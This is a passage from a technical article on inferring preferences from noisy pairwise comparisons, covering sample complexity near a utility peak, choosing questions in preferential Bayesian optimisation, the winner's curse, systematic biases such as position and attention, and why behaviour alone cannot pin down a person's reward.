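| 2 | 98.6% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

The same reasoning applies to length or flattery. Researchers can randomise the order of the options, which turns position bias into a little extra random error. At a gap of 1, the better option then wins 83.7% of the time instead of 84.1%. But researchers can't randomise length this way, because it is part of the option and favours it in every comparison.

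The argument holds only if a large enough difference in quality can outweigh the order bias. If 4% of the answers instead come from people who click the first option without reading, order decides 4% of the answers however large the difference in quality is.

The human evidence on close pairs is mixed. Wu cites an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason. The Stack Exchange effect also appeared among answers with equal scores. But *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) found no significant tendency for students to favour the first or last project they had seen when ranking projects they had given the same grade.

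Equal scores also don't guarantee equal quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with the same helpfulness score. Irrelevant features may have decided some of those choices, but the scores are also too coarse to capture every real difference. Declared ties are no more reliable, because they depend on how the question is asked. Ou (2023), in *The Intelligence in the Loop*, compared six interfaces and found that people declared ties most often when they could sort the options into rating bands while ranking them.

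AI models can also be biased when they compare two options. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that when people had rated two spoken answers as tied, AI judges favoured the longer one. The researchers argue that this bias mainly affects pairs close in quality, which would explain why it barely changed the models' overall ranking of systems.

All of these studies looked at ties or near-ties, and none measured how the bias in people changes with the quality gap. There is good reason to expect irrelevant features to matter most in close comparisons, but no direct human evidence that they do. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same pairs in both orders, with utility gaps estimated from other people's answers. A constant bias of 0.2 in utility would change about 16% of the answers for tied pairs and 2% at a gap of 2, whereas careless clicking would change the same share of both.

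## How precisely can comparisons with random errors locate the best option?

Random errors, unlike systematic ones, average out over many answers, so if the noise model is right, the learned maximiser approaches the true one. How fast this happens depends on the shape of the utility near its peak and on which pairs the person compares. Convergence is very slow with the obvious approach of comparing the leading candidates with each other.

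### Halving the distance takes sixteen times as many answers

Suppose an analyst wants to show that 20° is better than some nearby temperature. The usual standard is a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good settings and an 80% chance of finding a real one. With √2σ = 1, the analyst can calculate in four steps how many answers the test requires.

1. Near a tie, the better option wins with a probability of about ½ + 0.4 × gap.
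2. After n answers, the observed share of wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n.
3. The test needs the excess over one half to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%), which gives n ≈ 12.3/gap².
4. Near a smooth maximum, an option at distance d from the peak is worse by ½Hd², where H is the curvature. Substituting this gap gives n ≈ 49/(H²d⁴).

Halving the distance divides the gap by four and multiplies the number of answers needed by sixteen. In the room example H is ¼, so it takes about 50 answers to tell 20° from 22°, about 790 to tell 20° from 21°, and about 12,600 to tell 20° from 20.5°.

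Reducing the regret takes fewer answers than reducing the distance by the same factor. Halving the distance quarters the regret, so halving the regret takes only four times as many answers. Someone who can't tell 20° from 20.5° loses just 0.03 in utility by choosing the wrong one.

The factor of sixteen comes from the rounded peak. If the person's comfort fell by the same amount with each degree away from 20°, the utility would have a sharp peak, and halving the distance would take four times as many answers. If the utility fell with the fourth power of the distance, the factor would be 256.

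It also depends on errors becoming more frequent near a tie. If the person instead chose wrongly 10% of the time regardless of the gap, about ten answers would be enough to tell which of any two temperatures the person prefers. Simulations that reverse a fixed share of the answers, as in the main experiments by Lin and colleagues, can therefore make the last stage of a search look much easier than it is for people whose errors follow the probit curve.

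### Comparing temperatures far apart

The analyst can do much better by asking about temperatures on opposite sides of the peak. Suppose the person compares 17°, which has utility −1.125, with 25°, which has utility −3.125. The gap is 2, so she chooses 17° in 97.7% of her answers. If her utility is symmetric and has a single peak, she prefers whichever temperature is closer to the peak, so a preference for 17° puts the peak below the midpoint, 21°. Six answers in a row for 17° are enough to establish this preference at the 5% level, and she gives six in a row 87% of the time.

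For a pair centred on c, with each temperature h degrees from the centre, the gap in the room example is

u(c − h) − u(c + h) = h(c − m)/2,

where m is the location of the peak. The gap is now proportional to the distance between the centre and the peak, not to its square, so halving the distance takes only about four times as many answers. The table compares the two approaches. The near pair is 20° against a temperature d degrees higher, and the far pair is 8° wide and centred on that higher temperature.

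| Distance d | Gap, near pair | Answers needed | Gap, far pair | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.5 | 50 | 4 | 6 |
| 1° | 0.125 | 790 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5° | 0.031 | 12,600 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.25° | 0.008 | 202,000 | 0.5 | 50 |

### What the far pairs assume

The saving depends on symmetry. Suppose the person minds cold slightly more than heat, so that her utility is

u(x) = −(x − 20)²/8 + k(x − 20)³,

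with a small positive k. The peak is still at 20°. The analyst moves the centre of the pair up or down until she splits her answers evenly and takes that centre as the peak. If the balanced centre is 20 + s, the difference between the utilities of the two temperatures is

−sh/2 + 2kh³ + 6ks²h = 0.

When s is small, the last term hardly matters and s ≈ 4kh². Doubling the width of the pair quadruples this error, and collecting more answers does not reduce it. The random error in the located centre has a standard deviation of about 2.5/(h√n) for n answers near the balance point, so it shrinks as the pair gets wider.

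The next table shows both errors for k = 0.005.

| Temperatures each side of the centre (h) | Error from the cubic term | Random error, 100 answers | Mean regret, 100 answers | Mean regret, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.02° | 0.25° | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| 2° | 0.08° | 0.13° | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| 4° | 0.33° | 0.06° | 0.014 | 0.013 |

With 100 answers, the middle width is best. With 10,000 answers, random error is small at every width, so the narrowest pair is best. The best width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6), where n is the number of answers, and the regret at that width falls as n^(−2/3).

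Comparisons locate the peak less precisely when the utility curve is less regular. Suppose the utility is −(x − 20)²/4 below 20° and −(x − 20)²/8 above it, so it falls twice as steeply on the lower side. The balanced centre then misses the peak by 0.17h, an error proportional to the pair's width. With the best width for each n, the regret falls only as 1/√n, and halving the distance to the peak again takes sixteen times as many answers. The benefit of far pairs therefore comes from knowing the shape of the utility.

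### Pairs can also be too far apart

If the person compares 13° with 29°, the gap is 4 and she will choose 13° almost every time. The analyst quickly learns that the peak is below 21° but not how far below, because the person would give the same answers if the peak were at 19°.

*Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) describes a way to estimate the utility gap between two options by asking a person to compare them repeatedly until her answer changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model with noise scale s, the estimated gap is s × (1 + ½ + … + 1/r), where r is the number of identical answers before the change. For example, three answers for x and then one for y give an estimate of 1.83s in favour of x. Individual estimates are rough, but on average they equal the true gap exactly. Larger gaps take more answers to estimate, with an average of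 3 when the options are equal, 5.7 when the gap is 1.5s and 149 when it is 5s. In the paper's simulations, the method gained the most precision per answer when the gap was about 1.5s.

They also trained a small neural network on medical data using only simulated comparisons of its prediction errors, with a budget of 200,000 comparisons. When they cut the noise to one sixty-fourth but kept the pairs equally far apart, each estimate took about 30,000 comparisons, so the budget covered seven training steps and the error stayed at its initial 1.05. When they moved the pairs closer together, the error fell to about 0.65.

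Part of that waste comes from waiting for a change of answer. In the same study, a simpler method that used only the winner of each comparison did slightly better on this task, with an error of 0.493 against 0.503, using pairs that were further apart. A method that uses comparisons only to choose which way to move can work with more widely separated pairs than one that estimates the size of the gap.

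### What the theory guarantees

Theorists usually ask how the regret falls with the number of answers, T, in the worst case over a whole class of utility functions. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied utilities whose curvature stays between two positive limits. They describe the noise by how reliability fades near a tie, assuming that the better option wins with a probability of at least

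½ + μ × gap^a

for small gaps, where μ is a positive constant. Gaussian and logistic errors have a = 1. For any a above zero, they prove that no method can guarantee a regret that falls faster than T^(−1/(2a)), and they give an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It adjusts one feature of the option at a time, using a binary search that tolerates noise.

With a = 1, the regret falls as 1/√T and the distance to the peak falls as T^(−1/4), so halving the distance takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Noise with a sharper peak at zero makes close comparisons more reliable, which corresponds to a smaller a. With a = ½, the regret falls as 1/T. With a = 0, the error rate is constant and the regret can fall exponentially.

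Jamieson and colleagues also prove that noisy numerical scores have the same 1/√T limit, so the parallel that Shah and colleagues found between comparisons and ratings extends to finding the best option.

Cauwet and Teytaud (2016), in *Noisy Optimization*, achieve regret that falls as 1/N, where N is the number of noisy evaluations. In their simplest case, the utility is −(x − m)², with m between −1 and 1, and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1. Their algorithm compares only −1 with 1. The utility of 1 exceeds that of −1 by 4m, so 1 wins with probability Φ(√8·m), and inverting this formula turns the observed share of wins into an estimate of m. If 1 wins 76% of the time, the estimate is 0.25. The squared error of the observed share falls as 1/N, and so does the regret.

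This doesn't contradict the earlier limit. The proof by Jamieson and colleagues uses quadratic utilities but confines all comparisons to a small region around the possible peaks. The region shrinks as T grows, so no two points in it are far apart, whereas Cauwet and Teytaud's algorithm keeps its two points far apart however precise the estimate becomes.

The faster rate requires the utility to be exactly quadratic and the analyst to know the shape of the noise distribution, though not necessarily its size. Cauwet and Teytaud confirmed the 1/N rate in simulations with two features, but their algorithm stalled when the noise was small, because one option won every comparison and the algorithm's cap on extreme estimates fixed the result at the wrong value. They suggest relaxing the cap gradually as answers accumulate. The algorithm also reuses each noisy evaluation in many comparisons, as if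 a person formed one impression of an option and compared it with many impressions of the other, but the rate is the same if every comparison has fresh noise.

*Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) gives an algorithm that requires less knowledge of the noise. The analyst doesn't need to know the link function, only roughly how it behaves near a tie. The algorithm estimates an uphill direction from each answer and takes a small step that way. For the usual smooth links, it reaches a regret of ε after about 1/ε² comparisons if the utility's curvature stays above some positive minimum, which matches the limit from Jamieson and colleagues. Without that minimum, the guarantee weakens to about 1/ε⁴ comparisons. When the peak is broad and flat, many options are nearly equal, so further improvements are hard to detect.

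*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) shows that comparisons without errors are nearly as good as exact utility values. For a smooth, concave utility over d features, its method needs about d/√ε comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the highest utility. This matches the best possible rate with exact values over a wide range of accuracies. If every answer is correct with at least some known probability above ½, repeating each question and taking the majority answer preserves the rate. Under the probit and Bradley-Terry models no such probability exists, because accuracy falls to ½ as the two options approach equal utility, and the paper leaves that case open.

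Chayti and colleagues address this question for a different goal, finding a point where the utility is almost flat. They prove that when there are many features, the number of comparisons must grow with the square of the number of features and the square of the noise, so doubling either one requires four times as many comparisons.

| Answers | Utility near the peak | Halving the regret multiplies the answers by | Source |
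|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Smooth | 1.4 | Richtárik and Mahran |
| Probit errors | Exactly quadratic | 2 | Cauwet and Teytaud |
| Probit errors | Quadratic plus a cubic term | 2.8 | Room example |
| Probit or Bradley-Terry errors | Curved, shape otherwise unknown | 4 | Jamieson and colleagues |
| Probit or Bradley-Terry errors | Possibly flat | at most 16 | Saha and colleagues |

### How a program chooses the next pair

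In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the program has a fitted Gaussian process and can use it to decide what to ask. If g is the fitted gap μ(x) − μ(y) and v is its remaining variance, the EUBO score of a pair (the expected utility of its better member) is

EUBO = μ(y) + gΦ(g/√v) + √v·φ(g/√v).

*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) extends EUBO to groups of more than two options and compares it with expected improvement (qEI), a popular rule from ordinary Bayesian optimisation. qEI picks the pair whose better option is expected to beat the current best by the most, counting shortfalls as zero.

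Suppose the current best option is 20° and the program knows its utility to be exactly 0. The other options have uncertain, independent utilities.

| Pair | EUBO | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20° and a familiar neighbour (−0.1 ± 0.1) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 20° and an untried option (−0.5 ± 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20° and a poor option (−2 ± 1) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Two untried options (−0.5 ± 1 each) | 0.06 | 0.36 |

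EUBO favours the untried option over the familiar neighbour because the untried option has a better chance of being much better than 20°, even though its expected utility is lower. Expected improvement instead selects the two untried options. Comparing them would show which is better, but not whether either beats 20°. With error-free answers, the EUBO value of each question is also the expected gain in utility from asking it, so the expected gain is 0.20 for the pair that EUBO selects and only 0.06 for the pair that expected improvement selects.

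Astudillo and colleagues prove that this flaw can stop expected improvement from ever finding the best option. They also show the problem on a test function with seven features, where the program started with many comparisons between one good option and random others. Expected improvement stalled, while EUBO kept improving. This situation is common because a company often starts with a well-understood design that it wants to beat.

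EUBO had the lowest regret after 150 adaptive questions on five of six simulated problems with four to seven features. Regret fell faster when the simulated person chose the best of four options instead of the better of two. Lin and colleagues also tested BALD, a rule that picks the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the utility function. BALD is designed to learn the whole function rather than find its peak, but its regret was close to EUBO's when both rules were limited to questions about achievable outcomes.

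The guarantees for EUBO are weakest near the end of a search. The formula doesn't include the noise in the next answer, so once only close competitors remain, the program may choose questions whose answers are almost random. Lin and colleagues prove that the loss from noise is at most 0.43σ under the probit model, and Astudillo and colleagues prove that it is at most 0.28s under the Bradley-Terry model. In the room example, the Bradley-Terry bound is about 0.16, more than the whole regret of choosing 21°. Astudillo and colleagues also prove that the regret eventually falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. But the proof assumes a finite set of options and either a minimum gap between any two of them or a constant error rate. These assumptions fail for a thermostat that can take any value and a person who struggles with near-ties.

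*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that chooses pairs to learn the slope of the utility function around the current best guess. It compares that guess with nearby points, chosen to reduce uncertainty about which direction is uphill, then steps in that direction. The paper reports that such local methods work best with many features and steep peaks, while methods like EUBO that search the whole space remain competitive on smoother problems with few features. A local method can settle on a minor peak, so it depends more on a good starting point than a global search does.

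### Why the apparent winner looks better than it is

Suppose an analyst estimates the utilities of 100 equally good options, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.3. Comparing each option 17 times with a reference of known, similar utility gives roughly this precision when √2σ = 1. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.5 on average, so the apparent winner will seem to lead the average option by about 0.75, although its true lead is zero. With 10 options the false lead would be 0.46, and with 1,000 it would be 0.97.

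Each option's estimate is right on average, but picking the highest one favours options whose errors happened to be positive. Best-of-N sampling also picks the answer with the highest score, so random errors in a reward model inflate that score.

If the options differ in true utility, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same as the error's. The winner's estimate then leads the average by 1.06, and half of that lead is real. A Gaussian prior corrects for the overestimate by shrinking every estimate towards the average. The table shows the winner's predicted lead under different priors.

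| Assumed standard deviation of true utilities | Predicted lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The correct prior removes the exaggeration completely. The posterior mean of each option is then its expected true utility given all the answers. This is true even if a program chose the pairs adaptively, and it is true of the option the analyst picks, because the analyst picks it using only those answers. Astudillo and colleagues recommend the option with the highest posterior mean, so its predicted utility would be right on average if their model were exactly correct.

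Besides the width of the prior, the noise level and link function have to be correct, and the program has to calculate the posterior accurately, which the Laplace approximation may not do. With many options, the analyst can estimate the right width from the data. In the example, the estimates have a variance of 0.18, of which errors account for 0.09. The remaining 0.09 gives the correct standard deviation of 0.3. If all the options were equal, errors would account for all the variance, and the prior would shrink every lead to about zero. With only five or ten options, this estimate of the width is unreliable.

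A correct prior also doesn't prevent the analyst from choosing the wrong option. The best of the 100 options is 0.75 above the average and the chosen one is 0.53 above it, so the expected regret is 0.22. When all the estimates are equally precise, shrinking them by the same factor doesn't change which option has the highest estimate.

As with chairs D and E, the prior can change the winner when some options have had less testing. If all 100 options are equally good, but half have an error of 0.1 and half an error of 0.5, the winner without a prior will almost always come from the less tested half.

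An analyst who doesn't trust the prior can retest the winner with new comparisons. Errors in the new answers didn't affect which option won, so they don't favour it. If the claimed lead over a typical option is 0.75, about 24 new comparisons between the two are enough to check whether the lead is real.

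## How far do systematic errors move the learned optimum?

Many systematic errors affect a comparison as if someone had added a fixed amount e(x), the *bias*, to the utility of each option x. The probability that the person prefers x to y then becomes

Φ((u(x) + e(x) − u(y) − e(y)) / √2σ).

This is the ordinary probit formula with u + e in place of u, so as answers accumulate, the fitted utility approaches u + e and the learned maximiser approaches the peak of u + e.

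The winter coat from the first example has this form. It makes every setting feel 2° warmer, which changes the utility of x degrees from −(x − 20)²/8 to −(x − 18)²/8. The second curve minus the first is a straight line that falls by 0.5 per degree, so wearing the coat is equivalent to a steady bias against warmth.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the same result for the Bradley-Terry model. If people habitually favour a familiar format or a concise answer, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly, so we can't detect it from the quality of the fit. The fitted scores put two options in the wrong order whenever the difference in bias favours the worse option and is larger than the difference in utility.

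### More answers make the wrong option more certain

Suppose the thermostat's display turns a more inviting colour as the temperature rises, which makes each extra degree seem 0.25 better than it is. The bias is e(x) = (x − 20)/4, and the person answers according to

−(x − 20)²/8 + (x − 20)/4 = −(x − 21)²/8 + 1/8.

The learned optimum is 21°, with a regret of 0.125. If the analyst compares temperatures 8° apart, the standard error of the estimated optimum is about 0.06° after 100 answers and 0.006° after 10,000, but the estimate centres on 21° in both cases. After 100 answers, the bias already causes more than 99% of the expected regret.

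The same split between errors appears in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), which studies comparisons of how a system behaves over time when the analyst can't observe its true state and has to infer it from an imperfect model. The bound on the error in the learned reward has one part that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on the errors in the model and doesn't vanish with more comparisons. Here the systematic error comes from the analyst's description of the options, so it can arise even if the people judging them are unbiased.

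### The displacement and the regret

If the bias is small, the analyst can calculate how far it moves the learned optimum using the curvature H of the true utility at its peak and the slope g of the bias there.

1. At the learned peak, u + e is flat, so the slopes of u and e cancel.
2. At a distance d from the true peak, the slope of u is about −Hd.
3. If the slope of the bias stays close to g over that distance, then −Hd + g = 0, and the displacement is d = g/H.
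4. The regret is ½Hd², which equals g²/(2H).

In the room example H is ¼. The table also shows a person who cares less about temperature, with a quarter of the curvature.

| Pull towards warmth, per degree | Curvature H | Displacement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/4 | 1° | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 2° | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1/16 | 4° | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 8° | 2 |

Doubling the pull doubles the displacement and quadruples the regret. Dividing the curvature by four multiplies both by four. Regret is higher with a flatter peak, even though a given displacement loses less utility, because the same pull moves the optimum four times as far and regret grows with the square of the distance.

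If the bias is also curved, the displacement becomes g/(H − e″), where e″ is the bias's second derivative. If the pull is 0.25 per degree at 20° and grows by 0.125 with each further degree, the learned optimum moves 2° instead of 1°, and the regret is 0.5. If the pull grew by 0.25 or more with each further degree, the bias would rise faster than the utility falls at every setting above 20°. The fitted curve would have no peak, and the learned maximiser would be the hottest setting the thermostat allows.

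### Several features at once

With several features, g becomes the list of the bias's slopes, one per feature, and H becomes a matrix of curvatures, whose off-diagonal entries describe how the features interact. The slope of the utility at a displacement d is −Hd, so the same steps give

displacement = H⁻¹g, regret = ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

If the features don't interact, their regrets add up, so the total regret grows with the number of biased features. For example, ten features, each with a pull of 0.25 and a curvature of ¼, give a total regret of 1.25.

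Interactions can make the effect larger and less predictable. Let t be the temperature and w the humidity, both measured from their best values, with humidity in steps of 5 percentage points. Suppose the utility is

−(t² + 1.6tw + w²)/8.

Because of the middle term, drier air partly makes up for extra warmth. The curvature is still ¼ in each feature, but only 0.05 in the direction of warmer and drier air. A pull of 0.25 per degree towards warmth, with no bias about humidity, raises the learned optimum's temperature by 2.8° and lowers its humidity by 11 percentage points. The regret is 0.35, almost three times the regret with temperature alone. An analyst who attributed the lower humidity to a bias about humidity would suspect a preference for dry air that the person doesn't have.

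### When only the size of the bias is known

An analyst may know how large a bias can be without knowing its slope. Suppose e(x) always lies between −ε and ε. The learned maximiser x̂ has the highest value of u + e, so

u(x̂) + e(x̂) ≥ u(x\*) + e(x\*),

where x\* is the true maximiser. Rearranging gives u(x\*) − u(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x\*). The right-hand side is at most 2ε, so the regret is at most 2ε, whatever the shape of the utility.

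If the utility also falls by at least ½Hd² at every distance d from the peak, then ½Hd² ≤ 2ε, and the displacement is at most 2√(ε/H). With ε = 0.125 and H = ¼, the regret is at most 0.25 and the displacement at most 1.4°. Dividing ε by 100 lowers the limit on regret to 0.0025, but it lowers the limit on displacement only to 0.14°, because that limit scales with the square root of ε. Without this condition, the displacement has no limit. If two very different options are almost equally good, a tiny bias can reverse their ranking and move the learned optimum from one to the other, though the regret is small.

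The bound is useful when the bias changes too quickly for the slope formula. Suppose the bias is a fine ripple of size 0.01 with a slope of 0.5 at the true peak. The slope formula predicts a displacement of 2°, but the ripple's slope reverses long before 2°, and the bound limits the displacement to 0.4°. For a smooth bias, the bound can be very loose. Between 16° and 24°, the pull towards warmth ranges from −1 to 1, so the bound allows a regret of 2, sixteen times the actual regret.

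Using wider pairs can also reduce the effect of a bias of limited size. For a symmetric quadratic utility, two temperatures h degrees on either side of a centre c differ in utility by 2Hh(c − x\*). If the biases on the two temperatures differ by at most 2ε, the centre at which the person chooses both equally often shifts by at most ε/(Hh). With pairs 8° wide and the same ε of 0.125, that is about 0.13° instead of 1.4°. Wide pairs don't limit the shift in this way if the bias keeps growing with distance, as the pull towards warmth does. Without the pull, the person chose 17° over 25° in 97.7% of her answers. With it, she chooses each equally often, and the analyst concludes that the best temperature is halfway between them, at 21°.

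### How good accuracy can hide the damage

A check on pairs with one clearly bad option would barely detect the pull towards warmth.

| Pair | Chooses 20°, no bias | Chooses 20°, with the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 20° against 16° | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 20° against 19° | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 20° against 21° | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20° against 22° | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 20° against 24° | 0.98 | 0.84 |

She still prefers 20° to 24° with probability 0.84, so she seems like a careful judge with some noise. She makes fewer mistakes than before on the cold side. But she now chooses 21° over 20° more often than not, so the fitted utility peaks at the wrong temperature.

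The share of correctly ranked pairs can also be high when the learned optimum is wrong. The whole-degree settings from 10° to 30° make 210 pairs, and in 200 of them one setting is better than the other. A utility curve that peaks at 21° ranks 181 of those 200 pairs correctly, ties 9 and reverses 10. Testing on held-out answers doesn't reveal the error either, because they contain the same bias, so the biased model predicts them better than the true utility would.

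### Position bias

Position bias does less harm than the pull towards warmth, because the analyst can randomise the order. Suppose the person adds 0.2 to whichever temperature she sees first. With a random order, the better option wins on average with probability

½[Φ(z + 0.2) + Φ(z − 0.2)],

where √2σ = 1 and z is the utility gap. This is exactly one half for a tie and more than one half for any positive gap, so the maximiser stays in place as answers accumulate. However, near a tie the analyst needs about 4% more answers to reach the same certainty, or 2.7 times as many if the position bias is 1 instead of 0.2. With only a few answers per pair, one option may come first more often by chance, so it is safer to show each pair equally often in both orders.

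Showing the options in a fixed order is riskier. If the analyst always shows the cooler temperature first, the balanced centre of a pair becomes 2 × 0.2/h degrees colder, where h is half the pair's width. The shift is 0.1° for pairs 8° wide and 0.8° for pairs 1° wide, so the learned optimum depends on which pairs the analyst chose.

This bias can be detected in the answers. The cooler option gets a bonus of 0.2 in 19° against 20°, in 20° against 21° and in 19° against 21°. If the bonus were part of each temperature's utility, the third bonus would be the sum of the other two, 0.4, so no utility function can reproduce all three exactly. Xing turns this into a test for the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) must add up to zero around every loop of options.

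Votes from Chatbot Arena fail the test by a small margin. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models, excluding ties. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds ran around loops, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06). The loops may also come from pooling different people and prompts, so they don't identify a particular bias. This kind of test would not detect the pull towards warmth, because that pull adds a fixed amount to each temperature's utility.

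### Favouring the current best option

In a sequential search, the person often compares each new option with the best one so far. If she favours the current best by b, a new option has to be better by more than b to win most of its comparisons. If the analyst repeats each comparison until the majority is clear, the search stops improving once the current best has utility within b of the maximum. In the room example with b = 0.2, this can happen anywhere within √(2b/H) = 1.3° of 20°. The bias has no fixed direction, so the search stops on whichever side of 20° it started.

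When each comparison gets only one noisy answer, favouring the current best also makes it less likely to be replaced by mistake. Suppose the search starts at 22°, the only alternative is 20°, and the winner of each round stays on for the next.

| Favour towards the current best (b) | 20° replaces 22° | 22° replaces 20° | At 20° after 2 rounds | At 20° in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
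| 0.2 | 62% | 24% | 70% | 72% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.6% | 13% | 91% |

A mild preference for the current best does no harm here, because it prevents more wrong replacements than right ones. A strong preference is harmful in a short search that starts from a poor option, which is usual when each comparison requires making a new product.

Order bias can build up when tasters compare each new sample only with the previous one, as in the method that Erarslan and colleagues designed for food and other products that don't keep. If tasters favour the previous sample by 0.2, the estimated utility of each new sample is 0.2 too low relative to the one before. By the tenth sample, the estimate is 1.8 too low relative to the first. A smooth prior reduces this drift when late recipes resemble early ones, because it makes similar utilities more probable for similar recipes. Making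 an early recipe again near the end would reveal the drift.

Analysts can estimate this bias because the same option can be the current best in some comparisons and the challenger in others. If 20° is compared with 21° many times in each role, the two estimated utility gaps differ by 2b. Analysts can then add b to the current best's side of the utility gap, as they would for an option shown first.

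### When judges can't tell the good options apart

If the person's just noticeable difference is γ, every temperature within √(2γ/H) of the peak seems as good to her as the best one. With γ = 0.3, this range runs from about 18.5° to 21.5°. When she directly compares two temperatures in this range, she answers at random or says "no difference", so something other than her preferences determines which one is selected as the optimum.

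When the answers contain no information about the top of the curve, the prior's smoothness assumption can determine where it peaks, as it did after the single answer about 20° and 24°. Comparisons with poorer options help locate the peak. If the person first notices discomfort at 18.5° on the cold side and 21.5° on the warm side, a symmetric utility must peak halfway between them, at 20°.

The other possible source of systematic error is an irrelevant feature. If the person compares every option directly with the true best, the regret can't exceed γ, because she notices any larger loss. But the regret can grow much larger if the search moves in small steps. For example, if she picks the warmer setting whenever she feels no difference, and each new setting is slightly warmer than the current one, the search can move well past her best setting.

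| Step size | Search stops at | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 21° | 0.125 |
| 0.5° | 22.5° | 0.78 |
| 0.25° | 24.75° | 2.8 |

Each step lowers her utility by less than 0.3, so she never notices a loss, but the losses add up. A single comparison with the starting temperature would reveal the error in the last two cases, because she would notice that 20° is much better than 22.5° or 24.75°.

A difference may also be hard to notice even though it matters a great deal. Xing distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from pairs that are "hard because hidden". An answer to a technical question may contain a serious error that most readers miss, for example. In Xing's model, an attention factor β multiplies the utility gap but not the bias, so the learned utility is βu + e. If β is the same for all options, the earlier derivation gives

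displacement = g/(βH), regret = g²/(2β²H).

Halving the attention doubles the displacement and quadruples the regret. With the pull towards warmth and β = ¼, the learned optimum is 24° and the regret is 2. For a person with a quarter of the curvature and full attention, the learned optimum is also 24°, but the regret is only 0.5. We can't tell from the comparisons which of these two people made them, because indifference and carelessness have the same effect on the answers.

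If attention varies between pairs, the fitted ranking can be wrong even without a bias term. Xing gives an example with three options, where A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's flaws are obvious next to B and easy to overlook next to A. The majority is right about every pair, but with 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128. The Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins when all pairs have equally many comparisons, so it puts B first.

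### Can comparisons separate bias from utility?

All the formulas for regret require the analyst to know something about the bias. The comparisons determine only the sum u + e, so for any utility v that an analyst proposes, the bias (u + e) − v explains the answers exactly. A fitted curve that peaks at 21° is consistent with all of these explanations:

| True best temperature | Pull towards warmth, per degree | Regret of choosing 21° |
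|---|---|---|
| 21° | 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 18° | 0.75 | 1.125 |

Xing proves a version of this result that also covers attention, and concludes that without further restrictions, a larger reward model, a Bayesian prior or more comparisons of the same kind can't solve the problem.

The argument extends from comparisons to all human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour under some planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. They also cite an earlier worst-case result. If the true reward could be anything, then whatever an AI system does, some possible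 reward gives it at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of possible explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and give three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces her behaviour.
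- She wants to do exactly what she does, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and the planner always makes the worst choice.

Any sensible explanation has an opposite that is almost as short, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. In the room example, the opposite is a person who wants to be uncomfortable but always picks the more comfortable temperature by mistake.

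Christiano, lead author on the backflip experiment, reaches a similar conclusion in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argues that even with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows a general way to work out what she wants. A perfectly accurate model of her behaviour reproduces her mistakes, so it can only imitate her. To do better than she does, an AI system needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't get one by predicting her behaviour more accurately. Christiano expects simple error models to be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company.

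### What could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as reasonable. An analyst can build such assumptions into the model, though observation alone can't justify them.

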